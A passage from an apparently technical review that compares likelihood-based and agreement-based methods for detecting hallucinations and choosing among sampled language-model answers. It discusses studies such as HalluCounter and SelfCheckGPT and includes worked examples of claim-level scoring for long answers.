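The largest gap was on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, while the best text-only score reached 0.85. With GPT-4o, both reached 0.84. Token probabilities had their largest advantage on a set of maths problems with GPT-4o mini, where their best score reached 0.85 and the best text-only score reached 0.75.

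Chauhan and colleagues conclude that token probabilities were consistently useful with the GPT models but sometimes uninformative or misleading with the Gemini ones. This may be because Gemini 2.5 models can reason at length before they answer. Once a model has reasoned its way to a name, it may assign high probability to every token of the final answer, even if it would have reached a different name on another run. Sampling again repeats the reasoning as well as the answer, so agreement between samples could reveal uncertainty that the final token probabilities do not. If this explanation is right, the case for ranking by agreement should be stronger for today's reasoning models than for the older models in most of the published comparisons.

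The grading in this study is unlikely to explain the result. A language model marked the answers, and its marks matched those of two human annotators on 96% and 99% of a sample of 400. The makeup of the text-only group is a more serious limitation, because it includes measures that do not use entailment, such as exact matching and the similarity of sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). The figures therefore show how well confidence can be judged from text alone and may overstate how well an entailment score would do.

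### HalluCounter's choice of response

Most of these comparisons test whether a score can flag a wrong answer, not whether it can find a better one in the same batch. *HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does both. It generates up to ten responses to a question and runs an entailment model on each pair of responses. For each response, it averages the probabilities of entailment, neutrality and contradiction across that response's comparisons with the others. The average entailment is the agreement score divided by the number of comparisons. The system also runs the entailment model on the question paired with each response to check whether the response is relevant.

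A classifier trained on labelled examples uses these figures to mark each response as hallucinated or not. If it marks fewer than half as hallucinated, the system looks at the responses that passed and picks the one with the highest value of:

0.3 × entailment with the question + 0.7 × average entailment with the other responses

If the classifier marks half or more of the responses as hallucinated, the system instead picks the response with the lowest contradiction score. According to the written description, it chooses only among the marked responses. With six bad responses and four good ones, this rule would return a bad one even if the classifier labelled all ten correctly. The rule seems meant to offer the least bad answer to a question the model can't handle, but choosing among the four good ones would make more sense.

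Urlana and colleagues asked expert evaluators whether they agreed with the system's choice. On responses from a mixture of models, the evaluators agreed in 82.4% of 500 cases with questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and in 84% of 500 cases with science, maths and general-knowledge questions. On responses from Llama 3 70B, the figures were 75.8% and 86%.

These percentages are encouraging, but they are not accuracy rates, because an evaluator could agree that a response was the best available even if it was false. Almost any rule will also choose well on an easy question if most of the responses are correct. The evaluation didn't include a comparison with a random pick or the most likely response, so it can't show how much the entailment scores contributed.

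A separate test compared HalluCounter's detection of hallucinations with that of other methods. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that checks whether other samples support an answer, is the most relevant rival because it does not need HalluCounter's training. Length-normalised entropy averages the negative mean log-probability over several samples, and is the usual likelihood-based alternative to semantic entropy. The F1 scores were:

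| Method | *Jeopardy!* questions | Science, maths and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| HalluCounter | **0.743** | **0.782** |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.651 | 0.674 |
| Perplexity | 0.487 | 0.678 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.441 | 0.707 |

HalluCounter scored highest on both sets, but its classifier was trained on labelled responses to questions from the same sources, so a comparison between the untrained methods is fairer. SelfCheckGPT did much better than both likelihood scores on the quiz questions and slightly worse on the others. Quiz questions suit a method that measures disagreement because their answers are facts, and a model that lacks the fact can produce a different name each time.

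### Answers that entailment models fail to match

Every method in this family depends on how well software can detect whether two answers agree. Hoche and colleagues argue that this comparison is the weak point, and that researchers have spent too much effort on new ways of combining poor comparisons.

They tested an entailment model on 1,000 pairs of correct answers. For each question, they sampled 20 answers, kept the correct ones, and paired the shortest with the longest. One pair was "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence saying that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. The entailment probability, averaged over both directions, was only 0.29. In another test, they paired full sentences with bare reference answers, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris", and the average was 0.27.

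Even a perfect entailment model would give a pair a score of only about 0.5 when one answer adds a detail. "Charles Darwin" does not entail that the book came out in 1859, so the correct probabilities would be close to 1 in one direction and close to 0 in the other. The low figure is therefore partly due to entailment not being quite the right test of whether two texts give the same answer to the question, since an extra detail is irrelevant to that. But the entailment model must also be making mistakes, because 0.29 is well below 0.5, and many of the pairs should score higher than 0.5 because neither answer adds anything to the other.

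Other ready-made comparisons make the opposite error and give high similarity scores to answers that disagree on the key fact. Hoche and colleagues changed only that fact in an answer, for example replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace, and a general-purpose sentence encoder still gave the two versions an average similarity of 0.91. The score mostly reflects that both sentences are about who wrote the same book. Similarity based on the language model's own internal representations was 0.87 for pairs that disagreed on the fact but ended in the same words.

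#### A comparison model trained for the task

Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement. Their encoder reads the question together with one answer and converts them into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two answers is the inner product of their lists. For training data, they sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 questions from Llama 3.1 8B and had another language model mark them against reference answers. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two correct answers and one incorrect answer. Each training example has an anchor (a correct answer), a second correct answer and an incorrect answer to the same question, and the training minimises:

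loss = max(0, similarity(anchor, incorrect) − similarity(anchor, correct) + 0.2)

The loss is zero once the anchor is more similar to the other correct answer than to the incorrect one by at least 0.2. Since all three answers concern the same topic and often share much of their wording, the encoder has to distinguish them by the fact that differs. Training with incorrect answers to the same question raised the encoder's average AUROC from 0.679 to 0.759, while training with answers to other questions raised it to 0.705.

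On the pairs of short and long correct answers, the trained encoder raised the average similarity from 0.29 to 0.80. They then used it in existing uncertainty methods, leaving the rest of each method unchanged. The tests covered six models and six question sets, none of which had supplied training data. Three models answered ordinary text questions and three answered questions about images, for 18 combinations in all. These are the average AUROCs:

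| Method | All 18, original | All 18, trained encoder | Text questions, original | Text questions, trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 | 0.580 | 0.761 |
| Kernel language entropy (heat version) | 0.677 | 0.756 | 0.674 | 0.786 |
| Spread of sentence embeddings | 0.679 | 0.759 | 0.682 | 0.786 |
| Average token entropy | 0.640 | 0.678 | 0.665 | 0.708 |

Kernel language entropy builds a network from entailment probabilities, and the method below it in the table measures how far apart the answers' embeddings are. Both use graded similarities, whereas semantic entropy reduces each comparison to yes or no. Average token entropy doesn't compare answers. For that method, the trained encoder was used to give more weight to the tokens that carry the answer.

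With off-the-shelf comparisons, semantic entropy did worse than average token entropy, which requires only one answer. The graded methods did better than both overall across the 18 combinations, but on text questions their lead over token entropy was only 0.01 to 0.02. On one text set, HotpotQA, token entropy beat the original form of every agreement method. These experiments therefore gave little reason to generate 20 samples with the original comparison model.

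The trained encoder improved the results in 120 of 126 comparisons and put every agreement method clearly ahead of token entropy, including its reweighted form. The effect was largest with Phi-3.5-mini on TriviaQA, where semantic entropy's score rose from 0.458, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.843. In that case the samples already contained a strong signal that the entailment model had obscured.

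The new encoder also takes much less computing time, because it processes each answer once instead of processing every pair. Comparing 20 samples took 0.03 or 0.04 seconds per question, instead of 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Generating the samples still takes as long as before.

An encoder trained only on matching pairs of correct answers may learn to recognise correct answers rather than matching ones, which would inflate its AUROC without making it a better judge of agreement. To address this concern, Hoche and colleagues gave the encoder two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France, and it gave them the same similarity score, 0.98, as two sentences naming Paris. A single example about a very famous fact is weak evidence, and a test on many pairs of matching false answers would be stronger. The encoder also worked well on models and question sets it had not encountered in training, which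 offers some reassurance.

#### What this means for the agreement score

The agreement score is graded, so it should be less affected by weak comparisons than semantic entropy is. If an entailment model gives two matching answers a score of 0.29, a yes-or-no rule counts them as unrelated, but the agreement score still includes the 0.29. The agreement score also needs no cut-off. With the trained encoder, moving the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 changed the average AUROC of discrete semantic entropy from 0.656 to 0.751, a difference almost as large as the gain from the encoder.

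Grading does not remove the problem, however. Imagine ten answers to the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Three are short and name Darwin, three are long and name Darwin, and four are short and name Wallace. Suppose the comparison gives 0.95 to two answers with the same name and a similar length, 0.29 to a short and a long answer that both name Darwin, and 0.02 to any pair with different names. The agreement scores are then:

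| Answer | Agreement score, entailment model | Agreement score, short and long pairs at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin, short or long | 2.85 | **4.38** |
| Wallace | **2.97** | 2.97 |

Six of the ten answers are right, but the agreement score chooses Wallace, the wrong answer, because the entailment model has difficulty with length. Grouping would also fail because it would split the right answers into two groups of three, each smaller than the group of four Wallace answers. If one of those four had named someone else, the agreement score would have chosen Darwin by 2.85 to 2.04, while grouping would have produced a three-way tie. In the original example, raising the similarity between short and long answers to 0.80, the trained encoder's average for such pairs, makes the agreement score choose Darwin by a wide margin.

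The encoder could replace the entailment model in the agreement score without any other change, since the score only adds up the rows of the comparison matrix. Hoche and colleagues tested only agreement methods that give one number per question, so it is unknown how much this replacement would help in choosing among candidates. It would also have a drawback, because the trained encoder ignores the direction of entailment and is meant to overlook extra detail, even when that detail is invented.

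Likelihood's advantage in the dialogue experiment by Wan and colleagues may also be partly due to a weak entailment model. They used an off-the-shelf model to compare conversational replies, which vary more in length and form than answers to factual questions.

### Samples that vary enough

Ranking by agreement also requires samples that differ, and short answers often repeat. In a small batch, the repeats give only a rough estimate of how common each answer is. In an example from Fadeeva and colleagues, a model is asked who sang "Thriller". Five random samples contain "Prince" three times and "Michael Jackson" twice, so the correct answer gets a confidence of 2/5, though five more samples might reverse the count.

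The beam-search method's distinct answers include both "Michael Jackson" and "M. Jackson". A likelihood score would treat these as separate answers, but adding their probabilities raises the confidence in the correct answer from 0.40 to 0.58.

The formula weights each comparison by the answer's share of the total probability, so that very unlikely answers have little influence:

agreement of answer y = Σ wᵢ · similarity(answer i, y), where wᵢ = p(answer i) / Σ p(answer j)

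The weighted version has no random error, but it ignores every answer that beam search did not find. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that it is more accurate than ordinary sampling whenever:

(1 − m) · d < σ/√M

Here m is the share of the model's total probability held by the M answers from beam search, d is the difference in average agreement between answers inside and outside that set, and σ is the standard deviation of a single comparison. If ten answers hold 60% of the probability and σ is 0.4, beam search is more accurate when d is below about 0.32. The earlier 84% threshold assumes the worst case, in which the answers outside the set are as different as possible from those inside it. If the answers outside the set are mostly odd wordings of the same few facts, d is small and a much lower share is enough. This probably explains why beam search did better on average even though few questions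 met the stricter condition.

This method needs the probability of each answer, so it no longer works from text alone. It also suits short answers best, because ten answers of two or three words can cover most of what a model is likely to output. Ten paragraphs account for a tiny share of the total probability, and beam search tends to return paragraphs that differ by only a few words. Random samples are likely to be more informative for answers of that length.

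Drawing more samples is a simpler way to reduce the noise, but it does not always help. HalluCounter's F1 changed by no more than 0.01 when the number of responses rose from three to five or ten, but in the dialogue experiment, ranking by agreement improved a lot with more candidates. These results are compatible because HalluCounter's F1 measures how well a trained classifier detects hallucinations. A larger batch is also more likely to contain a good answer, which can improve the final choice even if the score is no more accurate for each answer.

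## Ranking answers to one question versus sorting many questions

Most of the evidence for either score so far comes from detection across many questions. A strong result there does not guarantee that using the score to choose among the answers to a single question will work well.

### How a high AUROC can hide bad choices

Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and every answer to the easy question gets a higher confidence score than every answer to the hard one. Nine of the easy answers are right, and the wrong one has the highest score. Nine of the hard answers are wrong, and the right one has the lowest score.

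The ten right and ten wrong answers make 100 pairs:

| Right answer to | Wrong answer to | Pairs | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | 81 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | 0 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | 0 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC is 0.81, higher than any of the average AUROCs in the last two sections. Yet picking the top-scoring answer gives a wrong answer to both questions, while a random pick would be right half the time. The AUROC is high only because the score separates the easy question from the hard one.

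The problem is even harder to see in a larger test set. With 500 questions of each kind, there are 25 million pairs of right and wrong answers, but only 9,000 of them pair answers to the same question. Suppose the ten scores for each question lie close together and apart from those for every other question. Reversing the order of the scores within every question would raise the accuracy of the picks from 0% to 100% but change the AUROC by less than 0.0004.

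### Comparing answers to the same question

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, propose a measure that leaves out pairs from different questions:

within-question discrimination = pairs in which the correct response scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect response to the same question

Random guessing would score 50%, and the invented example above would score 0%. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong don't count because they have no such pairs. A question with 15 correct and 15 incorrect responses contributes 225 pairs, while one with 29 correct and 1 incorrect contributes 29. The measure therefore gives the most weight to questions with an even mix of correct and incorrect responses.

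The researchers sampled 30 responses to each question from nine open models of 2 to 123 billion parameters. The questions were maths problems, exam questions on many subjects and assorted reasoning puzzles, and the models reasoned step by step before answering. The first confidence score was the length-normalised probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, which gives the same ranking as the mean log-probability. For two other scores, the model rated its own response, once as 0 or 1 and once on a scale from 0 to 100. The last score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the token "1" when choosing between 0 and 1.

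| Score | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating, 0 or 1 | **0.005** | 52.2% |
| Self-rating, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Mean log-probability | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | **62.3%** |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and the share of responses that are correct, so lower is better. The best-calibrated score was the worst at comparing responses to the same question. The mean log-probability had the worst calibration but was second best at that task, so a standard evaluation would have underrated it. Still, its 59% is only nine points better than guessing. Taubenfeld and colleagues did not include an agreement score in this comparison.

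### Likelihood across a dataset and within one prompt

In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) report a less favourable result for likelihood. They tested models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families with eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, which covered maths, science, medicine, general knowledge, programming and following instructions.

Across a whole benchmark, more probable responses were usually more likely to be correct. The link was strongest on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and more consistent in models with post-training than in those without. The main figures make the link look stronger than it is, because Zenn and Geiping sorted the responses into ten groups by probability and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the scatter. Correlations calculated from individual responses had the same pattern but were less extreme.

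They then computed a separate correlation for each prompt across 32 responses. These correlations centred on zero for five of the six benchmarks, and only MATH500 had a positive average. Many single prompts had clearly positive or negative correlations, but that is weak evidence of a real relationship, since chance alone would give correlations across 32 responses a standard deviation of about 0.18.

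This analysis uses the log-probability of the whole response, summed over tokens rather than averaged. Zenn and Geiping repeated some of their analysis with the mean and found little change in the rank correlations across a benchmark, but they did not repeat the test on responses to one prompt. The 59% from Taubenfeld and colleagues is better evidence about the mean.

The sampling temperature also matters. The 32 responses were sampled at a temperature of 0.25, which would cut the probability of "that" in the textbook example from 0.08 to less than 0.001. This low temperature removes most improbable text before the ranking starts, so the responses differ less in likelihood and a link between likelihood and correctness is harder to detect. Ranking by likelihood did well in the dialogue experiment by Wan and colleagues, where looser sampling may have left more bad replies to reject.

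Zenn and Geiping also found that the correlation within a prompt tended to be higher when more of the 32 responses were correct, although the results varied widely. One explanation is that the model assigns higher likelihood to the kind of response it usually gives, whether or not that response is right. In that case, choosing by likelihood would help most on questions where a random pick is already likely to be correct.

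### From ordering pairs to picking a winner

Even a weak score can improve a choice among many candidates, because only the top-scoring one is chosen. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width, and a correct answer outscores an incorrect one 59% of the time. If six of ten candidates are correct, the top-scoring one is correct about 72% of the time, compared with 60% for a random pick.

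Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over exactly matching final answers, would do better in this batch. If the six correct candidates give the same answer, the vote is right every time.

Picking the top-scoring candidate does better than voting if only four candidates are correct and the six incorrect ones all match. Voting then always fails, while the top-scoring candidate is correct about 54% of the time. This is the best argument for using a score that ignores the other samples. But it assumes that the score works equally well on both kinds of question, and Zenn and Geiping's results suggest that likelihood works worst when correct responses are rare. Incorrect answers also often differ from one another, so a correct answer can win the vote with well under half of the samples.

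In practice, voting has usually been more accurate than choosing the most confident response. Taubenfeld and colleagues tried returning the response with the highest P(True), the score that best discriminated within questions in their tests. This was 1.9% less accurate than plain voting with five responses and 4.5% less accurate with ten. Choosing the most confident of ten responses was only about as accurate as voting among five. They did not run this test with the mean log-probability, but it discriminated less well within questions, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

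Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, got a similar result with a different score. Self-certainty uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have picked at each step, not only the one it did pick:

self-certainty = −(1/nV) · Σ log(V · p), summed over all V tokens in the vocabulary at each of the n steps

It measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token an equal chance. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split scores 0, a 90%/10% split scores 0.51, and a 99%/1% split scores 1.61.

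They tested it on maths problems and on predicting the output of computer programs, using Llama 3.1 8B and batches of 8 to 64 responses. Taking the first usable answer gave an average accuracy of 47.9%. Picking the response with the highest self-certainty gave 52.7%, and voting gave 56.1%.

Kang and colleagues also compared self-certainty with perplexity on one set of maths problems, after removing responses that contained no usable answer. Perplexity performed well with few candidates but was worse than self-certainty with 16 or more, and only self-certainty kept improving up to 64. On another set, they averaged self-certainty over the responses that shared a final answer and picked the answer with the highest average. This was much less accurate than voting, at 46.9% against 58.6% with 8 responses per problem and 32.9% against 63.4% with 64. A larger batch contains more odd answers that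 occur only once, and if just one of them has a misleadingly high score, it can be picked. Counting how often each answer occurs prevents this.

### Votes weighted by probability

A compromise is to let every response vote but give confident ones more weight. Taubenfeld and colleagues set the weight of response i from its confidence cᵢ:

weight = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σ exp(cⱼ/T), summed over all the responses j

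If T is very large, every response has nearly the same weight and the method reduces to plain voting. If T is close to 0, the method picks the answer from the response with the highest confidence score. Tuning T requires known answers, and it was done separately for each model and score on a tenth of the questions.

When length-normalised probability was the confidence score, weighted voting was 1.1% more accurate than plain voting with five responses and 0.8% more accurate with ten. With P(True), the gains were 1.6% and 1.1%. However, Zenn and Geiping found that plain majority voting mostly beat probability-weighted voting on three benchmarks for low-temperature samples from the Qwen3 models.

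The difference between summing and averaging log-probabilities is a likelier cause of the disagreement than tuning T. Taubenfeld and colleagues still gained 1.1% and 0.6% when they used the length-normalised probability directly as the weight, so tuning T is probably not the reason. Suppose two 300-token responses have mean log-probabilities of −0.20 and −0.22. Their sums are −60 and −66, so the first response is about 400 times as probable as the second. If Zenn and Geiping weighted votes by the probability of the whole response, as they measure it elsewhere, a single response could outvote all the others. With length-normalised probabilities, the first response would count for only 2% more than the second.

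Such a small difference rarely changes the result of a vote unless there is a tie. Ties seem to account for much of the benefit even with P(True). When Taubenfeld and colleagues used P(True) only to break ties, accuracy rose by 1.3% with five responses and 0.7% with ten, which was most of the gain from weighting.

Kang and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by using ranks. They order the N responses by self-certainty, and the response in position r casts (N − r + 1)^p votes for its final answer. The power p controls how much the ranking matters, and p = 0 is plain voting. Applied to the five answers about Elvis Presley's birthplace, with the mean log-probability in place of self-certainty, the method gives these totals:

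| Answer | Positions in the ranking | Votes, p = 0.5 | Votes, p = 1 | Votes, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tupelo (true) | 2 and 4 | **3.41** | 6 | 20 |
| Memphis (false) | 1 and 5 | 3.24 | 6 | **26** |
| Mississippi (true but vague) | 3 | 1.73 | 3 | 9 |

Plain voting would leave Tupelo and Memphis tied. A light weighting breaks the tie in favour of the true answer, but a heavy one makes the most probable response outweigh the others, so the false answer wins. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the best p on one set of maths problems rose from 0.5 with 8 responses to 1.2 with 64. The best single value of p raised average accuracy only from 56.1% to 56.5%.

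### The most central answer

Exact matching works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but not for free-form answers. The Radial Consensus Score from Nguyen and colleagues avoids this problem by picking the answer whose embedding is closest to the average. A simpler version picks the answer whose embedding has the smallest total squared distance to the others.

The most central answer is the one that would have the highest agreement score if cosine similarity replaced entailment. The embeddings all have length 1, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, and the answer with the smallest total squared distance has the highest total similarity. These experiments therefore test agreement in meaning but not entailment itself.

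Nguyen and colleagues used two sets of science questions, two of maths problems and one of logic questions, with ten candidates per question. These are the average accuracies for two of their five models:

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 53.8% | 58.3% |
| Highest mean log-probability | 31.8% | 53.1% |
| Majority vote | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Most central answer | 55.6% | 56.8% |
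| Nearest to a probability-weighted average | **55.9%** | **60.2%** |
| Oracle | 79.6% | 79.2% |

Choosing the most central answer beat choosing the answer with the highest mean log-probability for both models, by a very wide margin for Qwen. Compared with an unweighted average, weighting the average by likelihood helped Llama3.2-3B a lot but made little difference for the other four models.

Small differences in accuracy between the versions are weak evidence that one is better than another. The algebra above implies that, with equal weights, the most central answer is always the one nearest the average. But the published accuracies of these two selection methods differ by up to four points on a single question set, so some detail of the software must have affected the results.

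The oracle figures also overstate how much a better score could gain. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses include the right letter 94% of the time, but neither likelihood nor agreement can be expected to pick out a lucky guess.

#### Why likelihood failed on arithmetic

Much of the gap with Qwen2.5-3B comes from simple sums such as 23 + 47. The greedy answer was right 89.0% of the time and the most central answer 81.7%, but the answer with the highest mean log-probability was right only 36.0%. At least one of the ten candidates was right for 99.5% of the problems. When the number of candidates rose from five to 40, the accuracy of choosing by likelihood fell from 48.7% to 44.8%, while the accuracy of choosing the most central answer rose from 77.7% to 98.2%.

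Nguyen and colleagues do not explain the collapse, but their set-up suggests a reason. They sampled at a temperature of 1, kept empty and degenerate outputs, and told the model to put its final answer in curly brackets at the end. Kang and colleagues found that perplexity gives high confidence to responses with no usable answer. These responses often repeat text, stop early or run on without following the instructions. Ranking by likelihood may have picked many such responses from the Qwen candidates.

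The results fit this explanation. Likelihood also did badly with Qwen2.5-3B on the longer maths problems and the logic questions, which required the same format. It did not collapse on SciQ, a set of 1,000 science questions that have short answers and need no special format. The summed log-probability also scored 36.0% on arithmetic. A long loop would have a low sum, so the failures may have come from short, predictable replies that left out the brackets. The problem also depends on the model, since ranking by mean log-probability gave 96.0% on arithmetic with Gemma2-9B, the same as greedy decoding.

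If this explanation is right, the failure has little to do with hallucination, and software could prevent much of it by discarding responses without a usable answer before ranking the rest. This is a well-supported guess, but nobody has tested it on the Nguyen candidates.

#### Results on factual questions

The science questions are more relevant to hallucination because they mostly test whether the model knows a fact. On SciQ, the accuracies with ten candidates were:

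| Model | Greedy answer | Highest mean log-probability | Most central answer | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.3% | 59.2% | **65.2%** | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 66.2% | **70.1%** | 82.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 55.6% | 53.6% | **60.0%** | 79.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 63.1% | 61.1% | **68.0%** | 85.1% |
| Gemma2-9B | 67.6% | 66.3% | **74.2%** | 84.6% |

Ranking ten samples by mean log-probability gave about the same accuracy as a single greedy answer, which takes a tenth of the computation. This makes sense because greedy decoding also favors probable text. The most central answer was four to seven percentage points more accurate than the greedy one with every model. On GPQA, a much harder set of science questions, the most central answer was right 24–26% of the time across the five models, compared with 16–21% for the answer with the highest mean log-probability.

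One GPQA question shows the advantage over exact matching. It asks how fast a particle's spin oscillates after a magnetic field changes direction, and the answer is γB. Gemma2-9B gave this answer in six of ten responses but wrote it differently each time, for example as "gamma*B" or with extra text after it. Exact matching treated all ten responses as different answers, and the tie-break picked a wrong one. The embeddings of the six correct answers were close enough together for the score to pick one of them.

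The main weakness of these results is the rule used to mark answers. Nguyen and colleagues counted a science answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 was above 0.3, a rule that Santilli and colleagues found to agree poorly with people. The rule penalises extra words, and the mean log-probability tends to favour longer answers, so some of the mean's deficit may come from the marking. With Gemma2-9B on SciQ, the summed log-probability, which favours short answers, reached 72.9%, compared with 66.3% for the mean. But the most central answer still beat the sum in nine of the ten combinations of model and science set. A better marking rule might shrink the advantage of agreement, but it would have to change many results to remove it.

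These figures are also more favourable than the averages over all five question sets. With three of the five models, the greedy answer was more accurate on average than the most central of ten samples. Sampling at a temperature of 1 damages long chains of reasoning, and choosing the top-ranked sample did not always make up for the loss. Anyone who ranks samples should therefore compare the result with the greedy answer as well as with a random pick.

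### Larger models, and the missing test of entailment

In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) replace the general-purpose embeddings with ones trained for the task. They add six special tokens to the end of each response and use the model's internal representation of those tokens as a summary. Training makes the summaries of responses more similar if they reach the same answer and less similar if they don't. The method then picks the response most similar to the rest of the batch.

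They tested it on TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions that also supplied some of the training data. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single sample was right 62.4% of the time, majority voting among ten samples 72.7%, and the trained summaries 74.1%. With Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 85.2%, 86.3% and 86.3%. There was much less to gain with the larger model because a random candidate already belonged to the most common answer group 91.7% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the smaller one. Oh and Lee did not test picking by likelihood, so their results support agreement over a random pick but don't compare it with likelihood.

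None of these experiments uses an entailment model. No published study appears to have compared entailment agreement with likelihood for choosing among answers to the same question on recent models. Urlana and colleagues did not compare HalluCounter's choices with likelihood, so the direct comparison is still the dialogue experiment by Wan and colleagues, which used much smaller models.

The results for voting and embeddings may not carry over to entailment. When answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, exact matching already detects agreement, so an entailment model adds little and can introduce mistakes. When answers are freely worded, entailment could do better than embeddings because it can recognise that "Tupelo" and "Memphis" are incompatible even though both are southern American cities. It could also do worse. Hoche and colleagues found that entailment models often fail to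 match short and long versions of the same correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues avoided most of that problem by extracting the final answers before comparing them. This step would probably help an entailment model on questions with short answers, but it can't be used when the answer is a whole paragraph.

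## Long answers that mix true and false claims

A paragraph usually makes several claims, and some may be true while others are false. Suppose a user asks about Marta Lindqvist, an invented chemist, and the model writes:

"Marta Lindqvist was a chemist. She was born in Uppsala. She studied in Lund. She invented a new varnish. In later life she bred orchids."

She studied in Stockholm, not Lund, so the third claim is false and the other four are true. The text has 30 tokens, counting words and punctuation marks. Suppose the model gave "Lund" a probability of 30% and the other 29 tokens have an average log-probability of −0.30. The mean for the whole text is then −0.33. If the model had given "Lund" a probability of 90%, the mean would have been −0.29. An unusual choice of words elsewhere in the text could easily change the mean by as much.

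Comparing whole answers for entailment also works badly. Suppose a model can state twelve true facts about Lindqvist, and each biography it writes includes five of them at random. Two biographies will contain the same five facts with probability 1 in 792. Otherwise, each has a fact that the other lacks, so neither entails the other. Even a perfect entailment model would therefore find almost no agreement among entirely true biographies.

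### Testing each claim against the other samples

The usual solution is to score claims instead of whole answers. A language model splits the answer into short claims, and an entailment model checks each claim against the full text of every other sample. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compare many versions of this procedure. The simplest is:

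support for a claim = (1/m) · Σ p(sample j entails the claim), summed over the m other samples

This direction of entailment suits long texts, because a sample can contain many other details and still entail one short claim. With ten other samples, the Lindqvist biography might get these results:

| Claim | True? | Samples that entail it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | Yes | 10 | 1.0 |
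| She was born in Uppsala | Yes | 9 | 0.9 |
| She studied in Lund | No | 2 | 0.2 |
| She invented a new varnish | Yes | 7 | 0.7 |
| She bred orchids | Yes | 2 | 0.2 |

The software ranks whole answers by the average support for their claims, which is 0.60 for this answer. It can instead drop the claims whose support is below some threshold and have a language model write a new answer from the rest. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the error about Lund, but also the claim about the orchids.

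Scoring individual claims takes much more computation than comparing whole responses. In the experiments by Bouchard and colleagues, each response had about 25 claims. Ranking ten such responses by their claims would take ten language model calls to split them and about 2,250 entailment checks, compared with 90 checks for whole responses.

### SelfCheckGPT, an early version

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced an early form of this method that scores sentences. Its results are now mainly of historical interest because all the text came from GPT-3, which wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human annotators labelled 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely hallucinated.

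For each passage, Manakul and colleagues drew 20 more samples at a temperature of 1. In the entailment variant, a sentence's hallucination score is the average over the samples of:

exp(z_c) / (exp(z_c) + exp(z_e))

Here z_c and z_e are the entailment model's raw scores for contradiction and entailment. The formula leaves out the neutral label. Another variant uses a language model to judge whether each sample supports the sentence.

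The first two columns below give the area under the precision-recall curve. On this measure, random guessing scores the fraction of sentences that are in the target group. The last column gives the correlation with human ratings of whole passages.

| Score | Finding false sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0% | 27.0% | – |
| Mean log-probability | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
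| Least probable token | 87.5% | 50.5% | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | 92.5% | 66.1% | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT, language model | **93.4%** | **67.1%** | **0.78** |

Both variants clearly beat GPT-3's own token probabilities, but part of the task was easy because GPT-3 had invented some passages entirely. Manakul and colleagues also looked for entirely hallucinated sentences in just the other 206 passages. The entailment variant scored 45.2% on these, against 38.9% for the mean log-probability and 29.7% for guessing.

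### Claim support in newer models

Bouchard and colleagues tested five models from the Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o and Llama 4 families. The models wrote 500 biographies and 400 descriptions of chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, with ten extra samples for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the claims against Wikipedia, and GPT-4o's grades matched 89–92% of these on a sample of claims.

These are the correlations between each score and the share of a biography that was correct, for the four models with available token probabilities:

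| Score | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average support for claims | **0.73** | **0.69** | **0.68** | **0.56** |
| Average support for sentences | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Whole responses, word similarity (BERTScore) | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Whole responses, lack of contradiction | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

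Average claim support did best with all four models, although its lead over word similarity was negligible with the GPT models. Length-normalised probability was useless with the Gemini models, which fits Chauhan and colleagues' results on short factual questions. Scoring sentences worked worse than scoring claims, probably because one sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one.

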